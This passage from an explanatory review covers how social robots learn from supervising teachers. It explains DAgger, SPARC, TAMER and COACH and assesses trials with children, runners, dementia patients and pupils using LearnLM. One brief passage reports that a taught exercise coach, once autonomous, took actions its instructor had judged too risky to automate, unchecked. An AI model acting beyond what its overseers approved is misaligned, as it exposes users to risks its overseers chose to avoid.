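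Real robots may do much better than this, but no tighter formula holds for every problem. Ross and colleagues cite a case in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the item before. One wrong item leads to more, until a second error happens to correct the sequence. For 120 items, their formula for this case gives about 6.7 mistakes at an error rate of one in a thousand, and about 38 at one in a hundred.

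Their remedy was DAgger. The teacher acts in the first round, and in later rounds she gives the right action for each state the robot reached. After every round, the program trains on all the examples collected so far, and at the end the engineers keep the version that does best on a separate test. The limit then becomes, apart from a constant,

expected cost of the robot ≤ expected cost of the teacher + uTε

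Here ε measures disagreement in the states the robot itself reaches during training. The quantity u is the most a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 3 and ε is 0.01, the extra cost is at most 3.6, compared with 144 for plain copying. The guarantee assumes plenty of data and a number of rounds that grows roughly with u times T.

Whether this helps a social robot depends largely on u. If a clumsy hint delays the child by a few seconds, u is small, but if one tactless remark puts the child off for the rest of the session, u could be nearly as large as T, and DAgger's limit would be no better than the one for copying. Senft and colleagues point out that interactions with people often don't recover from errors, which is a reason to expect less from DAgger in a classroom than in a game.

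Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games, a kart race and Super Mario Bros., where it did better than earlier methods. A bad early policy in the kart race only drives the kart off the track, whereas a robot learning this way with children would try its early policies on them. DAgger can leave the teacher in control part of the time. For example, she might choose every action in the first round, half in the second and a quarter in the third, which would reduce early mistakes but not prevent them.

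DAgger can also be awkward for the teacher. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that constant switching between the robot's actions and the expert's can make the system swing back and forth, which makes it hard to give good corrections. In a variant called HG-DAgger, the expert takes over when she judges that the robot is in an unsafe state and hands back control when it is safe again. She can correct a vehicle that is drifting out of its lane this way, but she can't take back a remark that the robot has already made.

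More recent theory has revised the T² limit in both directions. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), compounding errors are relatively mild when the states and actions are discrete. That paper cites *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), in which Foster and colleagues found that switching to the logarithmic penalty described above can be enough to stop performance getting worse as the task gets longer. Plain copying may therefore work better than its reputation suggests.

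The problem is worse for continuous control, such as steering or moving an arm. The same paper cites Simchowitz and colleagues (2025), who showed that errors can grow exponentially and that no change to the learning procedure can prevent this in general. For example, if each step makes a deviation 5% larger, a deviation of 1 millimetre grows to about 35 centimetres after 120 steps. Engineers then have to change something other than the learning procedure, such as the data they collect or how many movements the robot makes per decision.

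The food-web tutor has a continuous state but picks from a fixed list of actions, so it is closer to the milder case. Copying might therefore work fairly well with enough recordings. But someone would still have to produce them, and the trained tutor would make its first mistakes in front of a child, with nobody able to stop it.

### One cycle of SPARC

In SPARC, the teacher decides before the robot acts. Senft and colleagues compare it to predictive text on a phone, which suggests the next word, lets the person typing choose, and learns from the choice.

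At first, the food-web program has no examples to learn from, so the teacher operates the robot by hand, as in a Wizard of Oz set-up. Each action she chooses becomes an example. The program soon starts proposing actions, and from then on each cycle runs as follows.

The program reads the state and scores every action for which it has examples. In Senft and colleagues' classroom study, it did this twice a second and proposed the highest-scoring action only if the score passed a threshold, which the program adjusted as it learned. The proposal appears on the teacher's tablet, where she can accept it, cancel it or choose another action. If she does nothing, the robot carries out the proposal after a short delay. The program then stores what happened and starts again.

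The length of the delay has varied. In the first version, which Senft, Baxter and colleagues described in *SPARC* (2015), the screen showed the name of the proposed action and a three-second countdown. The program made a proposal two seconds after each move by the "child" (played by a second robot), or after five seconds of inactivity. The supervisor could respond only while a proposal was on the screen. After each decision, the program retrained a small neural network from scratch on all the supervisor's decisions so far.

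Two later versions show more clearly how a robot learns from the teacher's responses. In one, a simulated robot learns to bake a cake. The other is the food-web tutor.

| Teacher's response | What the robot does | Score stored, cake version | Score stored, food-web version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Carries out the proposal after the delay | 0.25 for the proposal | +1 for the proposal |
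| Accepts | Carries out the proposal | (no such option) | +1 for the proposal |
| Chooses another action | Carries out her choice | 0.5 for her choice | +1 for her choice |
| Cancels | Does not carry out the proposal | (no such option) | −1 for the proposal |

Because the teacher stops bad actions, the robot seldom reaches the states that follow them. This protects the child but leaves the robot with little data on those states, a gap similar to the one that makes robots trained by copying drift. DAgger fills the gap by letting the robot make mistakes. With SPARC, the gap matters only if the robot later works alone and makes a mistake the teacher would have caught. The gap should shrink as the teacher needs to step in less often, because supervised sessions then look more like unsupervised ones.

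### Learning from a table of estimates

In *Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (2017), Senft, Baxter and colleagues combined SPARC with a simple form of reinforcement learning. They rebuilt Sophie's Kitchen, a computer simulation that Thomaz and Breazeal had used to study how people teach robots. To bake a cake, a virtual robot has to put a bowl on the table, add flour and eggs, mix them, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. The simulation has more than 10,000 states, and many actions ruin the cake. For example, putting the spoon in the oven ends the attempt.

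The robot looks at the object or place it is about to use, then waits two seconds. If the teacher clicks on something else, it does that instead. The program keeps a table with one estimate for each action in each state, and updates it with

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

This differs from Q-learning only in taking the highest estimate, max Q(s, a′), from the state the robot was just in instead of the one it has reached. Later successes therefore don't raise the estimates for earlier steps, and the robot learns only from what the teacher does. Senft and colleagues chose this to be sure that any improvement came from the teaching.

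Suppose α is 0.1, γ is 0.9 and all the estimates start at 0. The robot proposes a wrong move and the teacher allows it. The estimate for that move rises to 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, so the robot will propose it again the next time it is in the same state. If the teacher then chooses a better move, that move's estimate rises to 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.9 × 0.025), or about 0.052. Because this is higher than 0.025, the robot will propose the better move from now on.

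If the teacher lets the wrong move pass three times, that move's estimate reaches 0.074. Replacing it once then raises the better move's estimate to only 0.057, so the robot proposes the wrong move again. She has to replace it a second time to bring the better move up to 0.108. Giving more weight to a deliberate choice than to silence makes lapses easier to repair, but the teacher may still have to correct the same move more than once.

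A table of estimates is more flexible than a recording of the teacher's clicks. The robot can start from any point in the sequence it has learned, and if the teacher took a detour that led back to the same state, the robot can skip it. But what the program learns in one state doesn't affect its estimates for any other. In a kitchen with a limited number of states, the robot returns to the same ones often enough for the table to be useful. The food-web tutor would almost never get exactly the same 210 numbers twice, so it could almost never reuse an entry in its table.

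### Remembering only the features that mattered

For the tutor, Senft and colleagues replaced the table with a memory of examples. Each example contains an action, a score and a partial state, which includes only the features that the teacher marked as relevant. If she has the robot move the eagle to the rat, she can mark those two animals on the tablet. The partial state then contains only the distance between them and the energy of each.

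To compare an example with the current state, the program uses this formula, from Senft and colleagues:

similarity = 1 − (sum of squared differences over the marked features) / (number of marked features)

For each action, the program finds the most similar example and multiplies its similarity by its stored score to get the action's expected reward. It then proposes the action with the highest expected reward. An action without examples gets no expected reward, so the robot never tries an action just to see what happens.

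Suppose the state has only four numbers, [1, 0.2, 0, 0.5]. The first is the distance between the mouse and the wheat. The second jumps to 1 when the child feeds an animal and then fades, so 0.2 means the last feeding was a while ago. The third works the same way for the robot's last remark, and the fourth is the mouse's energy. The memory holds two examples, with a dash for each feature the teacher did not mark.

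- "Congratulate" has the partial state [–, 0.3, 0.1, –] and a score of +1. The differences are 0.1 and 0.1, so the similarity is 1 − (0.01 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.99, and the expected reward is also 0.99.
- "Move closer" has the partial state [0.4, –, –, 0.5] and a score of +1. The differences are 0.6 and 0, so the similarity is 1 − (0.36 + 0) / 2 = 0.82, and the expected reward is also 0.82.

The program therefore proposes congratulating the child.

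These scores are useful for ranking actions but easy to misread as confidence. If the numbers in a state were spread evenly between 0 and 1, an example unrelated to the current state would still have an average similarity of about 0.83, because the average squared difference between two such numbers is 1/6. The 0.82 for "move closer" is no better than that. The classroom version's threshold is useful because a program that always proposed its highest-scoring action would often propose a poor match.

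Marking features also avoids the problem PI-SRL would have in the food-web game, where trivial differences in all 210 numbers could outweigh a 0.3 difference in a dying bird's energy. If the teacher has marked only the bird's energy, a difference of 0.3 lowers the similarity to 0.91, while a trivial difference of 0.03 lowers it only to 0.9991.

A program can also work out on its own which features matter. Senft and colleagues cite an earlier method that did this from demonstrations, but it needed around 1,000 samples per participant. If a teacher marks the features as she goes, the robot doesn't need most of that data, though she has to make some extra taps.

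### What one cancellation changes

Suppose the teacher thinks it is too late to congratulate the child and cancels the proposal. The program stores a new example for "congratulate", with the partial state [–, 0.2, 0, –] and a score of −1. If the state hasn't changed, this example is now the closest for "congratulate". Its similarity is 1, so the expected reward falls from 0.99 to −1. "Move closer" still has an expected reward of 0.82, so the program proposes that instead if it passes the threshold.

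One cancellation is therefore enough to change the robot's next proposal. In the cake version, it could take two replacements to overcome three lapses. The older example of congratulating stays in memory, because the program discards an earlier example only if its partial state is identical to the new one's. The closer example determines the score, so here "congratulate" gets a positive score again whenever the second and third features add up to more than 0.3.

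The teacher would want the sum to rise when the child has just fed another animal, but it also rises when the robot has just said something. With the second feature still at 0.2 and the third at 0.15, the expected reward for "congratulate" is 0.99 again, so the robot would offer praise just as late as before, and immediately after its last remark. The program has recorded that the teacher rejected praise in one situation, but not which feature made her reject it. She would have to cancel again to correct this.

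Replacing a proposal has a different effect from cancelling it, and a teacher could easily miss the difference. Senft and colleagues write that when the teacher chose another action, the program learned from her choice but not from the proposal it replaced. Suppose she had responded to the proposed praise by choosing "move closer", with the same two features marked. "Move closer" would then have an example that matches the current state exactly, so its expected reward would be 1, just above the 0.99 for "congratulate". But if the mouse then got a little closer to the wheat, lowering the first feature from 1 to 0.8, the expected reward for "move closer" would drop to 0.98 and the robot would propose praise again. If she had cancelled the praise instead, its score would still be −1.

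This happened in the published minute of tutoring, when the teacher had the robot move the dragonfly instead of praising the child. The program gained an example of when to move the dragonfly, but none of when not to give praise.

The memory is also limited by the features available. Senft and colleagues point out that a teacher may base her decision on something the state doesn't include. If she cancels praise because the child looks close to tears, the program can only store the cancellation with features it has, such as the animals' energy. It may then hold back praise from a cheerful child whose animals are in the same condition. People can also disagree about what a mark means. Someone who marks two animals might mean the distance between them or only how hungry they are.

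The tablet can help the teacher notice such problems because it highlights the features that the program used for each proposal. If the robot proposes moving the eagle to the rat and the tablet highlights the frog, she can see that the program has learned the wrong lesson and correct the features without rejecting the action.

### When the teacher responds after the action

In TAMER, COACH and interactive reinforcement learning, the teacher mostly responds to what the robot has already done.

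With TAMER, the robot learns to predict the teacher's scores and takes the action with the highest predicted score. Like SPARC, TAMER can ignore later rewards. It can be hard to tell which action a score refers to, since the robot may have done something else by the time the teacher presses the button. SPARC largely avoids this problem because the teacher is responding to the proposal on the screen.

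COACH, which MacGlashan and colleagues introduced in 2017, is instead based on the assumption that a teacher scores an action by how much better it is than what the robot usually does. If the robot's typical action is worth 2 points to the child and pointing at a hungry animal is worth 3, the teacher's score for pointing should be about +1. Once the robot points at hungry animals regularly, its typical action is also worth 3, and she may stop giving any score for it. A program that used her scores as direct measures of an action's value might then rate pointing as no longer helpful. In COACH, the missing praise means that pointing is now about as good as what the robot usually does.

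In interactive reinforcement learning, the program adds the teacher's score to any reward from the environment and updates its estimates with the total. Senft and colleagues describe three additions by Thomaz and Breazeal. The teacher can click on an object to suggest that the robot use it. When several actions seem equally good, the robot looks back and forth between objects to show the teacher that a suggestion would help. After a negative score, the robot tries to undo its last action.

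The simulated robot can undo putting a bowl in the wrong place, but some actions can't be undone, such as putting a spoon in the oven or saying something to a child. The suggestions are also limited. In Senft and colleagues' version, the teacher could point the robot to an object within its reach, but could not tell it to go somewhere else. Even an expert following the best possible strategy could not prevent every failure during training.

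The two methods also differ in what the robot's gaze shows the teacher. In interactive reinforcement learning, it shows that the robot is unsure, whereas in SPARC it shows what the robot is about to do. A robot can be certain and wrong, so a teacher who sees only its uncertainty may get no warning of a mistake. Robots that ask for help only in unfamiliar states have the same problem. With SPARC, the teacher sees every proposed action, however confident the program is.

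Scoring an action afterwards is still useful. Senft and colleagues cite Kaochar and colleagues (2011), who found that feedback is poorly suited to teaching a policy from scratch but better for fine-tuning one. This makes sense because a untrained robot that receives a score of −1 learns only that one of 655 actions was wrong, whereas it can learn the right action from a demonstration. Once the robot behaves acceptably, the teacher can safely wait to see how the child reacts to an action before scoring it.

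### Counting silence as approval

SPARC saves the teacher effort by treating her silence as agreement. Confirming every proposal would be almost as much work as operating the robot by hand. But she may also be silent because she is looking at the child or hasn't decided yet, and the program counts that as agreement too. Senft and colleagues acknowledge that if she lets a wrong action through by mistake, the program reinforces it and she has to correct it later. In the simulated kitchen, this sometimes left the robot moving left and right repeatedly until the teacher broke the cycle.

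In the published minute of tutoring, the teacher responded to eight proposals, and three of those responses took her more than two seconds. With the two-second wait from the cake version, the robot would have acted on those three proposals before she responded. One was an encouragement, which she confirmed. The other two were congratulations, which she rejected, including the one just before the bird died, which took her 2.8 seconds. She might have responded faster with a shorter deadline, but she would also have had less time to think. A longer wait would give her more time, but the moment for praise might pass before the robot acted.

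Silence is least reliable as a sign of approval at the start, when the robot knows least. Suppose the teacher stays silent whenever a proposal is good and misses 5% of the bad ones. If 90% of proposals are bad, then out of every 1,000 she silently approves 100 good ones and 45 bad ones, so 31% of her silent approvals are wrong. If only 30% of proposals are bad, about 2% of her silent approvals are wrong. But this assumes that she keeps paying attention. If she relaxed once only 10% of proposals were bad, and missed 30% of those, about 3% of her silent approvals would be wrong.

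If the teacher misses a mistaken proposal, the food-web version stores it with the same +1 as a deliberate demonstration. The stored example matches that situation exactly, so the robot is likely to propose the same action when the situation comes up again, and the teacher may miss it again. If she notices it, cancelling it once in the same state, with the same features marked, removes the mistake completely.

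Giving silence a smaller score, as the cake version did, would not work as well here. If the program stored silent approvals with a score of 0.5, the expected reward from such an example could never exceed 0.5, even in an identical situation. An unrelated example that the teacher had chosen herself would usually score higher, averaging about 0.83. The designer would also have to change the similarity formula so that poor matches scored much lower.

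Another option is to let the robot act when the teacher is silent but store the action as an example only if she taps to accept it. If she missed a bad action, it would still affect the child once, but the robot wouldn't learn to repeat it. The robot would learn more slowly, because it would lose the examples in which her silence meant yes. A designer could also make the rule depend on the action, so that the robot gives encouragement after a short delay but always needs a tap before it moves an animal or comments on a mistake.

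## What did trials of teacher-supervised robots find?

Researchers have tested SPARC in the simulated kitchen, with the food-web tutor and, in an adapted form, with a robot exercise coach. Other teams have run related trials with dementia patients and secondary-school pupils. These trials provide good evidence that people who are not engineers can teach a robot to act acceptably. It is less clear whether users gained more than they would have from a simpler robot, because few of the trials included one for comparison.

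### Can people without technical training teach a robot?

Senft and colleagues asked 40 people to teach the simulated cook with both SPARC and interactive reinforcement learning. The participants were students and local residents, most of whom knew little about machine learning or robots. Half taught the robot three times with SPARC and then three times with interactive reinforcement learning, and the others did the reverse. Each session started with an untrained robot and allowed up to 25 minutes of teaching, after which the robot made one attempt to bake the cake alone.

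People did far better with SPARC. Their robots baked the cake in 79 of 120 solo attempts, whereas only five of the 40 participants managed to teach the whole sequence with interactive reinforcement learning. SPARC also led to fewer failures during teaching, such as putting the spoon in the oven. By their third session with it, the typical participant had no failures at all. The median teaching times, in minutes, were also shorter:

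| Method | First session | Second session | Third session |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC, used first | 9.0 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Interactive reinforcement learning, used first | 16.3 | 7.4 | 6.2 |
| SPARC, used second | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Interactive reinforcement learning, used second | 9.4 | 5.2 | 3.0 |

The times for interactive reinforcement learning also fell, but the robots did not get better at baking. Senft and colleagues suggest that some people lost motivation after their first failure.

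Participants also found SPARC less demanding. On a questionnaire about mental demand, effort, frustration and similar burdens, people who had used only SPARC gave an average score of 9.0, and those who had used only interactive reinforcement learning gave 12.9. The scale has about 20 points, and higher scores mean more work. At the end, 38 of the 40 participants preferred SPARC, and half of all participants gave control as a reason for their preference. Ten people, at least eight of whom preferred SPARC, thought interactive reinforcement learning was more natural, some because the robot seemed to think for itself.

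The experiment may exaggerate SPARC's advantage. With SPARC, the teacher could command any of the robot's actions, whereas with interactive reinforcement learning she could only direct it to objects within its reach. So we can't tell how much of the advantage came from checking actions in advance and how much from having more commands. A fairer test would give both groups the same commands and vary only whether they saw the robot's choice before or after it acted.

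Interactive reinforcement learning also did much worse than in Thomaz and Breazeal's original study, in which only one of 13 participants failed. Senft and colleagues point out that those participants knew more about machine learning. But they had also rebuilt the simulation from its published description, and their simplified update rule did not pass credit back to earlier steps. The simpler rule probably mattered little to teachers who could command each step, but more to those who relied on rewards.

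An expert also taught the robot five times with each method, following the best possible strategy. The robot baked the cake every time. Teaching took an average of 36 seconds with SPARC and 4.5 minutes with interactive reinforcement learning. There were no failures during teaching with SPARC and an average of 3.2 with interactive reinforcement learning.

The expert was one of the paper's authors, so these figures show what each method allows, not what a therapist or schoolteacher would achieve. The zero is also largely due to the design, because the robot can't fail if a teacher can replace any action before it happens and never makes a mistake.

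The kitchen is an easy place to learn, because the same action in the same state always has the same result. Senft and colleagues acknowledge that the robot could have baked a cake just by repeating the teacher's actions. Even so, the participants did not treat the robot as if it only repeated what they had shown it. Fifteen of them let it bake a whole cake without any commands before they declared it ready. The 79 successful robots had learned 47 different ways of baking the cake, which suggests that SPARC can adapt to a particular teacher's preferences.

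### Did the robot tutor learn to act like its teacher?

Senft and colleagues tested the food-web tutor with 75 children aged eight to ten in two primary schools in Plymouth, England, in three groups of 25. The first group had a passive robot, which explained the game but gave no help during play. The second had a supervised robot, which learned from a teacher through SPARC. The third had an autonomous robot, which used the policy from the supervised sessions. For this group, a program replaced the teacher and accepted everything the robot proposed.

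One teacher, a doctoral student in psychology, supervised all 25 children in the second group. She knew little about machine learning and did not know what the researchers expected to find. After she practised with two children, the researchers erased what the robot had learned and started the experiment. She later became one of the paper's authors. She is a reasonable stand-in for a professional who is not an engineer, but another teacher might have taught the robot better or worse.

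The teaching took just over three hours. Random exploration would probably have taken far longer to try every action even once. The robot avoided this by using only the actions the teacher had demonstrated, and the teacher concentrated on a few types. For example, she never had the robot move an animal all the way to its food, because moving it closer was enough of a hint.

The researchers tested the finished policy only after the 25th child. It might have been just as good after ten children, or it might have kept improving with another 25.

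For each action, the researchers measured the time since the child had last fed an animal. They analysed about 1,200 actions from the supervised sessions and 1,400 from the autonomous ones. The teacher's delays depended on the type of action, and the autonomous robot reproduced this pattern. For each of the five types of action compared, the data fitted "no difference in timing" between robot and teacher about five to eight times better than "a difference", a ratio known as a Bayes factor.

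The autonomous robot did not match how often the teacher used each type of action. For four of the five types, including congratulations and encouragement, the data were at least 20 times more likely if the robot and teacher differed than if they did not. The result for the fifth type, drawing attention to an item, was inconclusive. Senft and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arose because some stored examples match many situations, so the program uses them much more often than others.

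The match in timing is encouraging, but it is limited evidence that the robot had learned good judgement. Two tutors could both praise a child three seconds after a feeding, one because the child had just discovered that frogs eat flies and the other while a bird was dying. A simple timer that restarted with each feeding might also have matched the teacher's delays. Senft and colleagues acknowledge that their measures leave out many relationships between state and action. They chose them because a policy with 210 inputs and 655 actions is too large to compare in full.

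### What did the children gain?

Each child played four rounds of the game, and the researchers counted how many of the 25 correct links between an animal and its food the child found in each round. There was strong evidence that children with the supervised or the autonomous robot found more links than those with the passive robot, but no sign of a difference between the supervised and autonomous robots.

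The supervised robot also helped children keep their animals alive longer than the passive robot did. The autonomous robot seemed to do the same, but the evidence fell just short of the researchers' threshold. A comparison of all three groups was inconclusive. Differences were hard to detect partly because an animal that was never fed died after 2.25 minutes. Many children could not feed enough different animals in time, so their rounds ended at about the same point whatever the robot did.

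The children also took a test before the first round, after the second and after the fourth, in which they connected animals to their food. The researchers corrected the scores for guessing and measured how much of the missing knowledge each child had gained:

gain = (final score − first score) / (maximum score − first score)

For example, a child whose score rose from 0.2 to 0.3 out of 1 would have a gain of 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125. The average gain was 0.12 with the passive robot, 0.11 with the supervised robot and 0.14 with the autonomous one. The data fitted the hypothesis that the gains did not differ about seven times better than the hypothesis that they did.

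The study was too small to rule out a useful effect. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals puts the autonomous robot's advantage over the passive one between −0.05 and 0.09, and 0.09 would be a large improvement on a gain of 0.12. But the study provides no evidence that the robot's help taught the children anything beyond what they learned from the game.

The children may have found more links without learning more because the robot did some of the work. When it moves the mouse next to the wheat, the child only has to push the mouse a little further to complete the link, and may not think about why it is correct. Constant help may have had a similar effect on the children practising the Tower of Hanoi. The food-web children did no worse on their test, but a designer who judged the tutor by the game alone would have overestimated how much it taught them.

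The study also can't show that the teacher's policy was good, because it compared the taught robot only with one that gave no help. Senft and colleagues write that a random or hand-designed policy might have done just as well. This is a serious possibility, since random prompts did no worse than planned ones in the Portuguese hospital, though all of those prompts were well chosen. A food-web tutor would probably annoy children if it picked at random from all 655 actions, but it might not if it picked at random from the few types of action the teacher used.

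A robot that follows simple rules would be an even more useful comparison. An engineer could program it to congratulate the child soon after a successful feeding, encourage a child who has been stuck for a while, and occasionally move a hungry animal toward its food. If this robot did as well as the taught one, the three hours of teaching would have saved some programming but not produced a better tutor.

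### Learning what to do but not when

In *In-Situ Learning from a Domain Expert*, Winkle, Lemaignan and colleagues (2020) adapted the food-web tutor's learning method for a robot exercise coach. The robot stood beside a treadmill in a university gym and led people through Couch to 5K, a British health service programme that builds up from short runs to 30 minutes of continuous running over 27 sessions. It could praise runners, joke with them, comment on their speed, ask how they felt or tell them how much time was left. It could do so in different manners, such as challenging or sympathetic.

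A fitness instructor helped design the robot in six meetings totalling 12.5 hours, and wrote most of its lines. He then taught it during the exercise sessions. The robot's inputs included the runner's heart rate, speed, progress and answers to a personality questionnaire. The researchers had to remove facial expressions from the inputs, probably because vibration from the treadmill blurred the camera image. In this version, the robot still carried out an action that the instructor neither accepted nor refused, but the program scored it 0 instead of counting his silence as approval.

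Ten people aged 26 to 60 joined the 11-week study, and nine completed it. Each had at least 13 sessions with the supervised robot, so the instructor taught it for more than 100 sessions. The robot then led 28 sessions with no intervention from the instructor or the researchers, two to four for each runner.

The autonomous coach used its actions in much the same proportions as the instructor had. Its mix of actions also differed significantly between two runners whom the instructor had identified as needing different kinds of support. Winkle and colleagues conclude that the robot had learned what to do and for whom.

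However, the robot had not learned when to act. The program checked the state twice a second, and the robot made a suggestion every time because it had not learned that doing nothing can be the right choice. The researchers had already limited it to one suggestion every ten seconds to avoid flooding the instructor's tablet, and they raised the gap to 30 seconds for the autonomous sessions. The timing that runners experienced therefore came largely from a rule the researchers set by hand.

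This is almost the reverse of the result in the schools, where the robot matched its teacher's timing but not how often she used each action. The two robots used very similar learning methods, so the difference may lie in their inputs. The tutor's inputs included the time since several events, such as the child or the robot last touching an item. The coach's inputs included the time since its own last action, but the rest mostly described the runner and the programme. Winkle and colleagues blame their learning method and the lack of any way to record "do nothing" as a choice. The studies also measured timing differently, so the tutor could have matched the teacher's average delay after a feeding and still have spoken too often.

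The coach's ability to adapt to individuals also needs further testing, because all the autonomous sessions were with the nine people it had learned from. With so few runners, their personality scores could have served to identify each one. The program may have learned to repeat what the instructor did with a particular person, without learning how to treat a new person with a similar personality. The school trial of the autonomous tutor was a harder test in this respect, because the children were new to the robot.

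### Is a taught robot better than the alternatives?

Unlike the school study, the gym study included a robot that followed hand-written rules. Winkle and colleagues developed the rules with the same instructor and revised them during the study. For the first eight sessions, runners alternated between this robot and the one that was still learning. They met the rule-based robot again near the end. They knew the two robots had different programs, but not how the programs differed.

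The rule-based robot's mix of actions was very different from the instructor's, and the robot treated the two runners he had singled out almost identically. Some of this difference was unavoidable because the robot had fewer actions. The instructor left out jokes and calls to speed up, either because he could not say in general when to use them or because he thought they were too risky. A joke at the wrong time could spoil the session, and telling an exhausted runner to go faster could be dangerous.

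The instructor knew when to tell a joke to a particular runner but could not write a rule for it, which is a good argument for teaching by example. But learning from his example also let the autonomous coach take actions he had considered too risky to automate with rules, and nobody was checking them any more. This may be acceptable with healthy adults who can ignore the robot, but it would be harder to justify with patients or children.

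Some runners said the taught robot had become more helpful, for example by telling them to slow down when they were really tired. These comments are preliminary evidence. The runners had spent 9 to 13 sessions in a row with the taught robot before the final comparison, so they may have preferred it partly because they were used to it. Winkle and colleagues did not report whether the runners ran better, enjoyed the sessions more or were more likely to finish the programme with one robot than with the other.

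In *LEADOR*, Winkle and colleagues describe both the tutor and the coach as successes and base their design method on them. This is fair if success means a professional can produce a robot that works acceptably without supervision. The two studies don't show that users benefit more from such a robot than from a well-designed set of rules.

*Introducing CARESSER* (Andriella et al., 2022) compared a taught robot with the therapist who had taught it. Twenty-two people with mild dementia or mild cognitive impairment, most of them in their seventies, practised a sorting exercise. They had to find five of 15 numbered tokens and put them in order, for example odd numbers from highest to lowest. If they got stuck, the therapist or robot could offer help at seven levels, from reminding them that it was their turn to handing them the right token.

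CARESSER learns from a therapist, but it works differently from SPARC. The therapist first completed six rounds of the exercise with each patient and answered questions about what the patient could do. The program used this information to build statistical models of the patient and the therapist, then simulated further rounds with them. It worked out a reward that would explain the therapist's choices and calculated a policy from that reward. After each round the patient completed with the robot, the program updated the models and the policy. It offered more help if the patient was doing worse than with the therapist and less if the patient was doing better.

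The therapist sat behind the patient and rated each level of help the robot chose from 1 (lowest) to 5. His average rating rose from 3.5 in the first round to 4.8 in the sixth, with little change after the fifth. The robot therefore started with a mediocre policy, and because the therapist did not approve its actions in advance, the patients experienced its early mistakes. These did little harm because every option was a form of help.

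Patients did better with the robot than with the therapist, needing an average of about 9.4 attempts to place the five tokens, compared with 11.6. Their results also varied less from round to round. The robot gave less explicit help, with about 34% of it pointing to the location of the right token or to the token itself, compared with 41% of the therapist's. Patients found the exercise more mentally demanding with the robot, rating it 6.3 out of 10 compared with 5.2, but no more frustrating.

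The comparison has a serious weakness. Every patient worked with the therapist first and with the robot about a week later, so some of the improvement could be due to practice. Andriella and colleagues consider this unlikely because the patients already knew this kind of exercise, had memory problems and saw new numbers each time. But people can get better at a procedure without remembering the numbers they practised on. The steadier results with the robot may also be partly due to the better average. Nobody could finish in fewer than five attempts, so results have less room to vary when the average is close to that minimum.

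The therapist may also have been a weak standard of comparison. He had several patients a day, and those he saw in the morning did better than those he saw in the afternoon. The researchers suspect he got tired or bored. If so, a robot that helps equally well all day could be useful even if it is no better than a fresh therapist. Only one therapist took part, and he had also helped design the robot's behaviour and was the one who rated it. Andriella and colleagues call their findings preliminary and say they need to test them with more therapists.

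As with the exercise coach, the robot did not learn when to step in. The researchers set it to wait as long as the therapist had waited, on average, before helping. An average is a reasonable starting point, but a patient who is about to find the right token needs more time than one who has forgotten the rules.

### What did supervisors correct?

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports the largest of these trials, which tested a chat program rather than a robot. The program was LearnLM, a language model that Google had adapted for teaching. Over seven weeks, 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British secondary schools used Eedi, an online mathematics platform. When they got the first question of a unit wrong, 91 of the pupils received a pre-written hint and the other 74 chatted with a tutor. The platform randomly assigned each chat to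 a human tutor who wrote the messages alone or to one who supervised LearnLM, which drafted them.

The 17 tutors were qualified teachers. When they supervised LearnLM, they had to approve, edit or replace every draft before the pupil saw it. This is stricter than SPARC, which treats silence as agreement. But the trial tested only the approval step. The published procedure does not include live learning from the tutors' edits, so repeatedly removing the same kind of remark would not make the model less likely to suggest it again.

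The tutors approved 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts without any change. The figure is 76.4% if we include drafts with changes of only one or two characters, usually to an emoji. At least one of these small changes fixed an error that could have confused a pupil. The model had given the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, and the tutor changed the 2 to a 3.

Tutors most often changed a draft because of the pace of the conversation (44% of changes). LearnLM tended to draft repeated requests for pupils to explain answers they had already got right. One tutor described pupils who just wanted to go back to the lesson. Another 34% of the changes made a message clearer or more accurate, and about 20% adjusted its tone.

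Like the exercise coach, the language model was better at producing reasonable remarks than at stopping at the right time. The two programs had little else in common, and the model had far more training. Their shared weakness suggests that timing is generally difficult for machines that work with people, and that a supervisor may be most useful for deciding when the machine should stay quiet.

Pupils did about as well with supervised LearnLM as with a human tutor alone. When they retried a question they had got wrong, 93.0% succeeded after a chat with supervised LearnLM, 91.2% after a chat with a human tutor and 65.4% after a hint. The researchers also checked whether pupils got the first question of the next unit right, as a sign that they could apply what they had learned to a new topic. The success rates were 66.2% with supervised LearnLM, 60.7% with human tutors and 56.2% with hints.

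On new topics, the difference of 5.5 percentage points in favor of supervised LearnLM has a 95% credible interval from −1.4 to 12.4, so the true difference could be zero or slightly negative. The LearnLM Team and Eedi estimate a 93.6% probability that supervised LearnLM was better, but they go too far in calling this a clear advantage. The model may also have contributed more than the difference suggests, because the same tutors worked in both kinds of chat. Several said they had picked up new ways of asking questions from LearnLM, which they could have used when writing their own messages.

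### Did the supervision protect anyone?

The tutors changed 926 of LearnLM's drafts before a pupil could read them. Most of the changes were small, and a review by tutors after the trial found five factual errors and nothing harmful. However, the review covered the drafts that tutors had edited or replaced, so it would probably have missed any error in a draft that a tutor approved unchanged. The review is therefore a poor test of how well supervisors notice mistakes, which is the main uncertainty about any method that depends on their approval.

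The trial also had no group of pupils who used LearnLM without supervision, because the researchers wanted an adult to take responsibility for every message. That caution was reasonable, but without such a group the trial does not show how much difference the tutors' changes made. The good results came from the model and the tutors together, so a school that bought the model without the tutors could not count on getting the same results.

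The food-web study is more informative here because it included both a supervised and an autonomous version of the same robot. Children did equally well with both on the tests and in the game, with no measurable difference. This is surprising because the teacher was still rejecting about as many proposals at the end of the training as at the beginning, so the autonomous robot must have carried out some actions that she would have cancelled.

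One explanation is that many of the actions she rejected were harmless. She admitted in her diary that she often rejected good suggestions. Another explanation is that the researchers did not measure the kind of harm she was preventing. They recorded feedings, game times and test scores, but not how often the robot annoyed, embarrassed or confused a child, which would not necessarily affect those measures.

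Two children dropped out of the supervised group, one from the passive group and none from the autonomous group. These numbers are too small to compare, but nothing in them suggests that the autonomous robot made children quit. The teacher and another researcher stayed in the room during every session, out of the child's view, so the study did not test what would happen if the robot tutor upset a child with no adult nearby.

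## How much of the teacher's time does this take, and can a machine take over?

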